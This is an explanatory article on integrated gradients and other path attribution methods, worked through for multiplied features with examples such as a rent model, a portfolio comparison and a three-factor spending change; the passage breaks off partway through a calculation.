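# How integrated gradients and other path methods divide credit for multiplied features

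## Baselines, path integrals and the problem a product poses

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's features. Features are the individual numbers that go into the model, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or each measurement in a patient's record. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed IG for neural networks with many layers in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but it also works on any other function whose slope exists almost everywhere.

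IG belongs to a family of path methods, which move the input gradually from a reference point to its actual value and record how much each feature changes the output along the way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe IG as still the most widely used of these methods, based on a survey of 105 works rather than a count of users. Later methods record the changes in the same way but use different paths. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists some that avoid regions where the model's slope is steep and others that average over many starting points.

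### Attribution, baseline and completeness

An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature as its contribution to the change in the model's output. That change is measured from a baseline, a reference input b = (b1, b2, ...), to the actual input x = (x1, x2, ...). Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people who blame a cause for an outcome compare what happened, at least implicitly, with a situation in which the cause was absent. For an image network, they suggest a black image as the baseline. They also recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, because dividing the change in output then amounts to dividing the output itself.

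Attribution is uncontroversial for a linear model. Suppose a model estimates the monthly rent of a flat as f = 200 + 15·x1 + 40·x2, where x1 is the floor area in square metres and x2 is the number of rooms. The baseline is a flat of 50 square metres with 2 rooms, with an estimated rent of 1,030. The flat to explain has 70 square metres and 3 rooms, with an estimated rent of 1,370. The change in feature i is di = xi − bi. The area increases by d1 = 20 square metres, and each adds 15 to the rent, so the area's attribution is 300. The room count increases by d2 = 1, and each room adds 40, so its attribution is 40. The constant 200 cancels because it is in both estimates.

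The two attributions add up to 340, the difference between the estimates. This property is called completeness, and it requires the attributions to sum to f(x) − f(b). For linear models, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its change, which *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) calls the canonical definition of an attribution.

Agreement also extends to some nonlinear models. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) considered sums of one-variable functions, f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ..., each of which may be nonlinear. They proved that only one attribution satisfies completeness and two mild conditions: a variable that has no effect on the function gets zero, and the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function. This attribution gives each feature the change in its own one-variable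 function. Methods that meet these conditions can therefore disagree only when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

### From small steps to a path integral

A partial derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. In the rent model, the partial derivative with respect to area is 15 everywhere. In most models it varies with the input, so its value at one point can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. With baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative at the input is 0. Multiplying that derivative by the feature's movement from the baseline would therefore give the feature no credit, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

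The remedy is to evaluate the derivative along the whole path. If we divide the interval from 0 to 2 into four steps of length 0.5, the derivative is 1 on the first two steps and 0 on the last two. The first two steps each contribute 1 × 0.5 and the last two contribute nothing, so the total is 1, which equals the full change in the output.

With several features the bookkeeping is the same, except that each has its own derivative and its own movement:

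1. Choose a route from the baseline to the input and cut it into small steps.
2. At each step, multiply each feature's partial derivative at that point by the distance that feature moves during the step, and credit the feature with the result.
3. Add up each feature's credits over the whole route.

As the steps shrink, these sums approach an integral. Write the route as γ(t), a point that travels from γ(0) = b to γ(1) = x while t runs from 0 to 1. The attribution to feature i is

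Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at γ(t)] · γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving at moment t.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the partial derivative times the rate at which that feature changes. Each term is the rate at which a feature accumulates credit, so over the whole path the credits add up to f(x) − f(b). This total is the same for every path from b to x, but the split among the features can depend on the path.

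IG uses the straight line, γ(t) = b + t·(x − b). Every feature starts and finishes at the same time and moves at the constant speed di, so the speed comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = dᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t·(x − b)] dt

A feature's attribution is its total change times the average of its partial derivative along the line. The rent model's partial derivatives are constant, so the derivative of 15 has an average of 15, and the formula again gives 300 and 40. Any other path would give the same numbers.

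For a large network, software approximates this integral by averaging the gradient, the list of all the partial derivatives, at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(b) and to add points if the two disagree. For example, f = x1·x2 rises from 0 to 6 between (0, 0) and (2, 3), so the attributions should sum to 6. With 20 points, each at the end of its step, they sum to 6.3, and with 300 points they sum to 6.02.

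### One feature at a time, and the Shapley value

On the straight line, all the features move together. A one-at-a-time path moves each feature fully to its final value before the next one starts. This path needs no integral, because only feature i changes during its move, so its credit is the output after the move minus the output before it.

Somebody still has to choose the order. Two features allow two orders, three allow six, and ten allow 3,628,800. The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging a feature's attributions over all the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that explanation methods called Shapley values differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. The version that belongs among the path methods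 uses the feature's baseline value. Economists who study cost sharing call this version the Shapley-Shubik method.

The computation needed for the average grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas IG typically takes a few hundred at most. Sun and Sundararajan also describe a close relation between the two methods. If each feature's change is divided into many small steps, and the feature that moves next is chosen at random each time, the result is a random staircase from baseline to input. As the steps get smaller, most of the staircases bunch around the diagonal, and for reasonably well-behaved functions the average of their attributions approaches that of IG.

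### Where the formula came from

The straight-line formula is decades older than the networks it is now used to explain. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, asked what taking part in a game is worth to a player when there are infinitely many players and no single one has any special significance. Their book followed in 1974. The first practical use was in Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, which sought fair rates for an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and must recover the full cost from many small users. The organisation was Cornell University, according to Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, which also explains how such a price works. Production grows from nothing to its final level with all the goods in fixed proportion,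 and at every instant the producer charges for each good at its current marginal cost, the cost of making slightly more of it. The good's price is the average charge per unit at the end. That price multiplied by the quantity is the IG formula with a baseline of zero.

The requirement in cost sharing that the shares cover all the costs is the same as completeness in attribution. But in cost sharing, demand starts at zero and no one's share can be negative. Sun and Sundararajan dropped both restrictions in 2011, so that variables could start at any value and a feature could lower the result. In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the Aumann-Shapley formula to deep networks under the name integrated gradients (IG), with a set of axioms to support the choice of a straight-line path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes SHAP, a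 popular explanation tool, as bringing the Shapley value into machine learning in the same sense that IG brought in Aumann-Shapley.

### Twelve units of credit for an output of six

With f = x1·x2 again, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6. An attribution method must divide that 6 between the two factors.

The obvious way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove it and see how much the output drops. Many explanation methods do this, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts them by how they remove features and how they summarise the effect. The simplest, occlusion, sets a feature to zero and records the drop in output. With x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the product is 6. Setting x1 to zero gives 0·3 = 0, and setting x2 to zero gives 2·0 = 0, so each removal lowers the output by 6. The two effects add up to 12, twice the output to be divided.

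The reverse test starts from the baseline and brings in only one input, and it fails in the opposite way. Bringing in x1 alone gives an output of 2·0 = 0, and bringing in x2 alone also gives 0. In the rent model, however, both tests give the canonical answer.

| Function | Removing each feature alone | Adding each feature alone | Change to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent model | 300 + 40 = 340 | 300 + 40 = 340 | 340 |
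| x1·x2 from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6 |

All the figures in the bottom row are correct. The output would be 0 without x1, and it would also be 0 without x2. Epidemiologists are familiar with this situation. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, discuss phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability in people who have certain genes and also eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Both conditions are necessary, so removing either one prevents every case. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the disease looks entirely genetic when people are compared with one another, yet the treatment is a change of diet. The same double counting affects a common public-health statistic, the fraction of disease attributable to an exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can sum to more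 than 100% across several exposures.

Halving both removal effects would bring their total down to 6, but halving doesn't work in general. With baseline (1, 1) and the same input, the output rises by 5, from 1 to 6. Resetting x1 to 1 lowers the output by 3 and resetting x2 to 1 lowers it by 4, so the removal effects sum to 7, and half of 7 is 3.5. Multiplying by 5/7 would give the right sum, but it adds the assumption that both effects overshoot in the same proportion, and nothing in the removal test supports that. To satisfy completeness, a method must divide the change in output among the features, whereas a removal effect measures how much the output depends on one feature when every other feature already has its final value.

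A derivative at a single point does no better. The partial derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, and with respect to x2 it is x1. At the input, multiplying each derivative by its factor's movement gives 3·2 = 6 for x1 and 2·3 = 6 for x2, which again total 12. At the baseline both derivatives are 0, so neither factor gets any credit. Butler and colleagues use the similar function 3·x1·x2 to make the general point that the influence of x1 can be measured only after fixing the value of x2 or averaging over its values. A path method takes the value of x2 from the path. At each small step, it credits x1 with the change in x1 times the current value of x2, so the division of the 6 units depends on how far each factor has moved while the other is moving.

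## Two factors: credit as the area under the path

The product x1·x2 is the area of a rectangle x1 wide and x2 high. When the features move from baseline to input, the rectangle grows from b1·b2 to x1·x2, and the added area has three parts:

x1·x2 − b1·b2 = b2·d1 + b1·d2 + d1·d2

The part b2·d1 is a strip down the right-hand side, as high as the original rectangle and as wide as the change in x1. The part b1·d2 is a strip along the top, which comes from the change in x2 alone. The joint term, d1·d2, fills the corner between the strips and appears only when both features have changed.

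From (1, 1) to (2, 3), the changes are d1 = 1 and d2 = 2. The strips have areas of 1 and 2, and the corner, which is the joint term, has an area of 2, for a total of 5. The removal test gave 3 and 4 for this case because resetting x1 to its baseline removes the strip of 1 and the whole corner, and resetting x2 removes the strip of 2 and the whole corner. The sum of the two removal effects therefore exceeds the change in output by the joint term. Bringing in each feature alone adds only the strips, so the sum for that test falls short by the same amount. With a baseline of (0, 0), the strips have no area, and the joint term is the entire output of 6.

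Sun and Sundararajan describe the standard practice in investment analysis, which leaves the joint term undivided when explaining why a portfolio did better or worse than a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark holds 100 in some class of assets and earns 5% on it, while a manager holds 150 and earns 8%. The manager makes 12 and the benchmark 5, a difference of 7. The larger holding accounts for 50 × 5% = 2.5, the better choice of assets accounts for 100 × 3% = 3, and the remaining 50 × 3% = 1.5 goes into a separate slack term. Sun and Sundararajan object that the slack term makes the total correct but yields no insight. IG adds half of it to each of the other terms, giving 3.25 and 3.75. This removes the remainder but hides the fact that 1.5 of the gain required both decisions.

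### The area rule

The partial derivative of x1·x2 with respect to x1 is x2, so every path method gives x1 the integral of x2 dx1. On a graph with x1 across and x2 up, this is the area between the path and the horizontal axis. Rescaling both features separates what depends on the path from what doesn't. As long as both features change, let

u = (x1 − b1)/d1 and v = (x2 − b2)/d2

so that u and v each run from 0 to 1. Substituting x2 = b2 + d2·v and dx1 = d1·du into the integral gives

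A1 = ∫ (b2 + d2·v)·d1 du = b2·d1 + L·d1·d2, where L = ∫ v du

Completeness then fixes the other attribution:

A2 = b1·d2 + (1 − L)·d1·d2

Each feature gets the credit for its own strip on every path. The path affects only how credit for the corner is divided, and that division depends only on the joint share L, the area under the path in the square where u and v run from 0 to 1.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate this with the simplest case, the product x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), which needs no rescaling. The attribution to x1 is the area under the path, and the attribution to x2 is the area above it. Together they fill the square, whose area of 1 equals the change in output. The curve in their drawing has less area below it than above it, so x1 gets less credit than x2, even though the two features play the same role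 in the product and both go from 0 to 1. A straight line divides the square in half and gives them equal credit.

The speed at which the input moves along the path doesn't affect the area or the attributions. Sun and Sundararajan point out that the attributions depend only on the set of points the path passes through. For a single product of two factors, even different paths give the same attributions if the areas beneath them are equal. Path methods therefore vary less for this function than Sundararajan and colleagues suggest when they describe each monotone path between two points as giving a different attribution method.

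### Four routes from (0, 0) to (2, 3)

On the straight line v = u, the area under the path is 1/2. If x1 moves first, v stays at 0 while u goes from 0 to 1, so the area is 0. If x1 moves last, v is already 1 when u starts to move, so the area is 1. On the curve v = uᵖ, the area is L = ∫ uᵖ du = 1/(p + 1). With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), x1 gets an attribution of 6L and x2 gets 6(1 − L).

| Route | Joint share L | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
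|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Curve v = u² | 1/3 | 2 | 4 |

When x1 moves first, it goes from 0 to 2 while x2 is still 0, so the product stays at 0. Then x2 goes from 0 to 3 with x1 already at 2, and each unit of x2 adds 2 to the output. The feature that moves later gets the credit for the joint term because the other feature is already at its final value.

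The curve v = u² shows the same effect more mildly. In the original units it is x2 = 0.75·x1². When x1 is halfway, at 1, x2 has reached only 0.75, a quarter of its final value. So x2 makes most of its change late, when x1 is large, and gets 4 of the 6 units. With p = 1/2, x1 lags behind instead, so x1 gets 4 and x2 gets 2. With a very large p, x2 hardly changes until x1 is close to its final value, and L approaches 0.

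The curve also gives the same result as a weighted average of the two one-at-a-time orders. The factor x1 gets 6 when it moves last and 0 when it moves first, so weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give it 6/3 + 0 = 2. In general, L is the weight on the order in which x1 moves last. Sun and Sundararajan proved that for a multilinear function of any number of variables, every path method is equivalent to a weighted average of one-at-a-time orders. The Shapley value gives both orders a weight of 1/2, so it equals IG for a product of two factors.

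The same ambiguity appears in the algebra without any path. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) studies systems that rank items by score, where the quantity to divide is the difference between two items' scores rather than a change from a baseline. When the score is x1·x2, Cheng writes this difference in three ways. The first multiplies the gap in x1 by the first item's x2, the second by the second item's x2, and the third by the average of the two. In each case the gap in x2 gets whatever multiplier makes the sum correct. All three are exact, and they match L = 1, L = 0 and L = 1/2, in that order. Cheng considers the straight line attractive because it is simple and complete, but not mandatory. Choosing L = 1/2 therefore needs a separate argument, and people usually look for one in a set of axioms.

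### Paths that turn back

On a monotone path, no feature reverses direction. Both u and v then stay between 0 and 1, and u never decreases, so the area under the path can't be negative or larger than the area of the square. L therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the two paths that change one feature at a time reach these limits.

A path that turns back can go outside these limits even if it never leaves the rectangle between baseline and input. Suppose the route from (0, 0) to (2, 3) begins with a full lap of the rectangle:

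1. x2 rises to 3 while x1 is 0, and the output stays at 0.
2. x1 rises to 2 while x2 is 3, and x1 gains 6.
3. x2 falls back to 0 while x1 is 2, and x2 loses 6.
4. x1 falls back to 0 while x2 is 0, and the output stays at 0.

The input is back at its baseline, but x1 has an attribution of 6 and x2 has −6. If x2 now moves to 3 and then x1 moves to 2, x1 gains another 6. The final attributions are 12 and −6, with L = 2. They add up to 6, so completeness holds. Every extra lap would transfer 6 more from x2 to x1.

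Completeness doesn't rule out such results. An attribution of −6 to x2 makes little sense, because raising x2 never lowers the output in this rectangle. Sun and Sundararajan exclude these paths by requiring every path to be monotone. On a monotone path, a feature that increases can't get a negative attribution if raising it never lowers the output.

### Comparing two paths with Green's theorem

The area rule is a special case of a result that also covers functions other than products. Suppose both features increase and two paths have the same start and finish, with one above the other on the graph. For the same small step in x1 on either path, x1 receives credit equal to the length of the step times the partial derivative of f with respect to x1. The value of x2 differs between the paths, so the derivative and the resulting credit may differ too.

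The size of the discrepancy depends on how fast the derivative changes as x2 rises from the lower path to the upper one. This rate of change is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other. Adding it up over the vertical gap gives the discrepancy for one step, and adding up all the steps covers the whole region between the paths:

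A1 (upper path) − A1 (lower path) = ∬ ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 dx1 dx2, over the region between them

By completeness, A2 differs by the same amount in the opposite direction. This calculation uses Green's theorem, which turns a sum around a closed curve into a sum over the area inside it. Sun and Sundararajan call it Stokes' theorem, the name of its general form, and compare it to the fundamental theorem of calculus. That theorem gives the change in a function between the two ends of an interval from its derivative inside the interval. In Green's theorem, a region replaces the interval and its boundary replaces the two ends. If the paths cross, the calculation applies to each enclosed piece separately, with a minus sign for pieces where the paths have switched order.

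For x1·x2, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference in credit between two paths equals the area between them. The area under the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3) is 3, and the area under the curve x2 = 0.75·x1² is 2, so switching from the line to the curve moves one unit of credit from x1 to x2. For 5·x1·x2, the same switch would move five units.

Each one-at-a-time path encloses a triangle of area 3 with the straight line, and the two triangles lie on opposite sides of it. One path therefore gives x1 three units more credit than IG does and the other gives it three units less, so their average equals IG's credit. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) use this symmetry in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* to prove that IG and the Shapley value agree for any number of features, provided the model consists only of one-variable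 functions and products of two features.

Green's theorem also explains why all path methods agree on an additive model, which is a sum of one-variable functions. The model's mixed second derivative is 0, so the region between two paths contributes nothing. Cheng proved the converse for smooth functions: if the attributions are the same on every path between every pair of points, the function must be additive. The path therefore matters when the features interact, not whenever the function is nonlinear. The nonlinear function x1³ + exp(x2) gives the same attributions on every path, but x1 + x2 + 0.01·x1·x2 does not, although it is almost linear for small inputs.

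In most trained models, the mixed second derivative varies across the input space, and one-at-a-time paths can pass through regions with few training examples. Ward and colleagues tested this by training a classifier made of many decision trees on 600 two-feature points clustered around (0, 0) and (1, 1), which left the other two corners of the square nearly empty. For test points on the diagonal, the Shapley value and a version of IG adapted to trees both gave the two features nearly equal attributions. They then added 200 training points spread evenly over the square but kept only the original 600 as baselines. The Shapley value then gave the first feature up to six times as much as the second, while the IG attributions remained fairly stable.

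Ward and colleagues recommend the straight line when no other path has a clear meaning, since it usually stays closer to the data. Their experiment shows that the Shapley value is sensitive to the corners, but it doesn't show that the higher ratio was wrong. The true pattern in the corners was lopsided, and the extra points let the classifier learn it.

### When the signs change

The product x1·x2 equals 1 at both (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the change to divide is 0. The strips are b2·d1 = −2 and b1·d2 = −2, and the joint term is 2·2 = 4. The attributions are therefore −2 + 4L to x1 and 2 − 4L to x2.

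| Route from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0 | 0 |
| x1 first, then x2 | −2 | 2 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 2 | −2 |

If x1 rises first, while x2 is still −1, the product falls from 1 to −1. Then x2 rises while x1 is 1, and the product returns to 1. In the other order, x2 causes the fall and x1 the recovery. The credit for x1 is therefore negative on one monotone path and positive on the other.

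IG gives each feature zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Along the straight line, the product falls from 1 to 0 at the midpoint and then climbs back to 1. Each feature gets −1/2 on the way down and +1/2 on the way up. Both features are relevant despite their zero credit, because changing the sign of either one at the end would change the output from 1 to −1.

A slight rearrangement of the area rule shows when such disagreements are possible:

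A1 = d1·[(1 − L)·b2 + L·x2]

On a monotone path, the attribution to x1 is the change in x1 times a value between the baseline and final values of x2. If those two values have the same sign, the attribution to x1 has the same sign on every monotone path. The disagreement in the table arises because x2 passes through zero.

IG can give nonzero attributions even when the total change is zero. Suppose a shop raises a price from 1 to 3 and its sales fall from 3 to 1. Revenue is 3 before and after. IG credits the price with 2 × 2 = 4 and sales with −2 × 2 = −4, the change in each times the average of the other. Moving the price first gives 6 and −6, and moving it last gives 2 and −2. On all three paths, the higher price raises revenue and the lower sales reduce it. The joint term is −4 because the features move in opposite directions, so each feature gets a lower attribution when it moves last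 than when it moves first.

### A product and its additive look-alike

The functions x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 both rise from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). IG gives each feature 1/2 in both cases, so the attributions alone don't reveal which function produced them. But if one feature returns to 0, the product drops to 0, while the average drops only to 1/2.

This is an example of a general point by Butler and colleagues, that you can't tell from ordinary attributions whether features interact. They propose applying IG twice. The attribution to x1 is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it between the features. For the product, the attribution to x1 is x1·x2/2, which the second application splits equally between x1 and x2. For the average, it is x1/2, which doesn't depend on x2, so all of it stays with x1. At (1, 1) the results are as follows.

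| Function | x1 with itself | x1 with x2 | x2 with x1 | x2 with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The zeros in the middle columns show which function is additive. Butler and colleagues also tried the method on a model trained on 500 noisy examples from a formula with eight features, some of them multiplied together, and it recovered the groups of features that interact. Although the table detects the joint term, it doesn't isolate it. For the product, half of the total is in the columns where a feature is paired with itself, even though changing either feature alone from a baseline of zero leaves the output unchanged.

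Comparing the two one-at-a-time orders is a cheaper check. By Green's theorem, the attribution to x1 when it moves last, minus its attribution when it moves first, is the mixed second derivative added up over the whole rectangle. It also equals

f(x1, x2) − f(x1, b2) − f(b1, x2) + f(b1, b2)

which takes only four runs of the model. The result is 1 for the product and 0 for the average. A result other than 0 proves that the features interact. A result of 0 is weaker evidence, because positive and negative interactions in different parts of the rectangle can cancel out.

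### Why gradient times input counts the product twice

Gradient times input is faster than IG because it doesn't follow a path. It multiplies each feature's value by its partial derivative at the input. At (2, 3), it gives each factor of x1·x2 the 6 units calculated earlier, for a total of 12, twice the output.

Both figures of 6 appear in the table of routes above, but on different rows, because each feature gets 6 on the route where it moves last. The derivative at the input measures a feature's effect when the other factor is already at its full value. Gradient times input therefore treats both features as the last to move, which is impossible on any single path.

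IG corrects the double counting by averaging the derivative along the straight line from (0, 0). The derivative with respect to x1 is x2, which rises steadily from 0 to 3 and so averages 1.5 rather than 3. The attribution to x1 is then 2·1.5 = 3. Similarly, x1 averages 1, so the attribution to x2 is 3·1 = 3.

Ramsauer (2026), in *What Input×Gradient Misses*, derives the general form of this correction. IG equals the derivative at the input times the feature's change, minus a term that depends on how the derivative varied along the path. If the derivative changes at moment t, the first fraction t of the path lacks that change, so the derivative at the end exceeds the path average by t times the change. For x1·x2, the derivative with respect to x1 grows at a constant rate of d2, and the average of t is 1/2, so the correction is d1·d2/2, half of the joint term. From (0, 0) to (2, 3), the correction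 reduces each feature's credit from 6 to 3. Ramsauer's own example is f = x² with a baseline of zero, where a feature multiplies itself. Gradient times input gives 2x², and the correction reduces this to x².

Double counting is a practical problem in networks that contain products. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found it in Mamba, a type of network for text and other sequences. Each block of the network multiplies one signal by another, called a gate, and computes both from the same input. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the network and aims to keep the total the same at every layer. The basic version of this method, which is equivalent to gradient times input, doubled the total at every gate. *MambaLRP* fixed this by giving each of the two signals half of the credit, as IG would for that product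 alone with a baseline of zero.

They also tried treating the gate as a constant, which gives all the credit to the other signal, as if it had moved last. To compare the two versions, they progressively masked parts of the input and scored how the model's output responded. Halving scored 1.98 against 1.58 on film reviews and 4.72 against 3.59 on photographs. The results favour halving for finding the words and pixels that matter to the model, but a masking test can't show that half is the correct share of a joint term.

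The rule is still in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) halves the gradients through gated products to score the importance of a language model's internal components. But it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two runs of the model, so the starting point is generally not zero. Halving gives the exact total only from a baseline of zero, where the joint term is the whole product. From (1, 1) to (2, 3), the derivatives at the input times the changes are 3 and 4. Halving them gives 1.5 and 2, which add up to 3.5 instead of the product's actual change of 5, because it halves the strips as well as the corner. IG subtracts only half of the joint term, which is 1, from each, giving 2 and 3.

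## Three factors: dividing a change in spending

A product of three factors has four joint terms, one for each pair of factors and one for all three. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a manufacturer that buys a material from a foreign supplier. Its spending is the amount it buys times the price per unit in the supplier's currency times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending rises by 86, from 4·1·1 = 4 to 5·12·1.5 = 90.

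The manufacturing department affects the amount of material, since a more efficient factory needs less. The procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate. If the firm bases bonuses on the attributions, the choice of method affects people's pay.

One option is to multiply each factor's change by its partial derivative at the final values. This gives 12·1.5·1 = 18 for the amount, 5·1.5·11 = 82.5 for the price and 5·12·0.5 = 30 for the exchange rate. The total is 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual rise. Derivatives at the initial values give 1, 44 and 2, a total of only 47.

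Both errors come from the joint terms. If we write each final value as its baseline plus its change and multiply out, the 86 splits into seven parts.

| Factors that must change | Part of the rise in spending |
|---|---|
| Amount alone | 1 |
| Price alone | 44 |
| Exchange rate alone | 2 |
| Amount and price | 11 |
| Amount and exchange rate | 0.5 |
| Price and exchange rate | 22 |
| All three | 5.5 |

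The total from the derivatives at the initial values leaves out the last four rows. The total from the derivatives at the final values includes each pair's term twice and the three-way term three times, so it is 47 + 2·33.5 + 3·5.5 = 130.5.

### The six orders

Changing one factor at a time always gives the right total, but there are now six orders to choose from.

| Order of change | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
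|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| Price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| Rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

The price gets the most credit in every row, but its attribution ranges from 44 to 82.5. The amount gets between 1 and 18, and the exchange rate between 2 and 30. The exchange rate gets thirty times as much as the amount in the top row, but a ninth as much in the last of the six orders.

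The order is often the one in which somebody listed the variables. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) calls this dependence on numbering an adverse property of one-at-a-time methods. Averaging over all the orders removes the dependence.

### The straight line

On the straight line, the amount is 4 + t, the price is 1 + 11t and the exchange rate is 1 + 0.5t. The amount's partial derivative is the price times the exchange rate, so its IG attribution is

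1 · ∫₀¹ (1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t) dt = 1 + 5.75 + 1.83 = 8.58

This is the same as the Shapley value. Sun and Sundararajan give the general formula for x1·x2·x3, which works for both methods:

A1 = d1 · (2·b2·b3 + b2·x3 + x2·b3 + 2·x2·x3)/6

The other two attributions come from swapping the roles of the factors in the same formula. The price receives 11·(8 + 6 + 5 + 15)/6 ≈ 62.33, and the exchange rate receives 0.5·(8 + 48 + 5 + 120)/6 ≈ 15.08.

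The weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 are counts of the six orders in which the factors can move. The first factor moves before both of the others in two orders and after both in two. In the remaining two orders it moves second, after a different factor each time.

### Why IG and the Shapley value agree

The Shapley value and the straight-line path both divide each joint term equally among its factors. When factors change one at a time, a joint term goes entirely to whichever of its factors changes last. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and each of the term's k factors comes last in 1/k of them, so each gets 1/k of the term. On the straight line, every factor has completed a fraction t of its change at moment t. When one factor takes a small step, the product of the other k − 1 changes has therefore reached a fraction tᵏ⁻¹ of its final value. The factor's share is the integral of tᵏ⁻¹ from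 t = 0 to t = 1, which is 1/k.

The amount's credit is therefore its own 1 plus half of 11, half of 0.5 and a third of 5.5, which again adds up to 8.58. Every multilinear function is a sum of such products, so the two methods agree on all multilinear functions. They also agree when any one-variable functions are added to the sum.

In this breakdown, only 2 of the exchange rate's 15.08 comes from the exchange rate alone, while 11 is half of its joint term with the price. Had the price stayed at 1, the exchange rate would have added between 2 and 2.5 to spending.

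### Where the agreement ends

Sun and Sundararajan also proved the converse, that if IG and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and every input, the function must be the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. For other functions, the two methods can still agree at particular points. For x1²·x2², both give each feature 1/2 from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), by symmetry.

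The proof starts with two features and uses Green's theorem. On any rectangle, IG equals the average of the two orders only if the mixed second derivative has the same total over the triangles on either side of the diagonal. If the methods agree everywhere, the two triangles within the rectangle's lower-left quarter must also have equal totals, as must the two within its upper-right quarter. The diagonals of these quarters lie along the rectangle's diagonal, so subtracting the quarters from the large triangles leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, whose totals must be equal.

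This holds for rectangles of any size and position. Repeating the step matches a tiny rectangle with another of the same size far below it and to the right, so the mixed second derivative has the same value in both places. Any two points have a third point below and to the right of both, so the derivative is constant everywhere. The function is then a constant times x1·x2, plus one-variable functions. With more features, the argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed. The simplest product the argument rules out is x1²·x2, in which a factor repeats.

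### Every path as a weighting of orders

For two factors, the joint share L is the weight on one of the two orders in which the factors can change. Similarly, for any multilinear function, the credit from any monotone path is a weighted average of the credits from the different orders. This can be proved using random jumps.

Suppose each factor jumps from its baseline to its final value at a random time, independently of the others, and the probability that it has jumped by time t equals the fraction of its change that the path has completed by then. Each factor's average value at time t is then its value on the path. Because the jumps are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the average partial derivative with respect to each factor also equals the partial derivative on the path. The path's attributions are therefore the average attributions of the random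 jumps. Since the jumps happen one at a time, the path's attributions are a weighted average over the orders in which the factors can change.

If the price lags along the path, completing only t² of its change when the other factors have completed t, it jumps last with probability 1/2, in the middle with probability 1/3 and first with probability 1/6. Each probability divides equally between the two orders with the price in that position. Weighting the table of orders this way gives 6.29 for the amount, 68.75 for the price and 10.96 for the exchange rate, which matches the path integral exactly.

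The argument fails when a factor is squared, because the average of a square isn't the square of the average. For a multilinear function, however, any path method needs only the function's values at the corners of the box between baseline and input, which has eight corners for the spending formula.

### A faster calculation for one product

The number of corners doubles with every extra factor. Calculating one factor's attribution directly in a product of 20 factors requires going through 524,288 possible sets of other factors that have already moved. Sun and Sundararajan avoid this by grouping the sets by size, since all sets of the same size have the same weight.

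For the amount, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the price. The product is 1 if it hasn't moved and 12 if it has, so the list is [1, 12].
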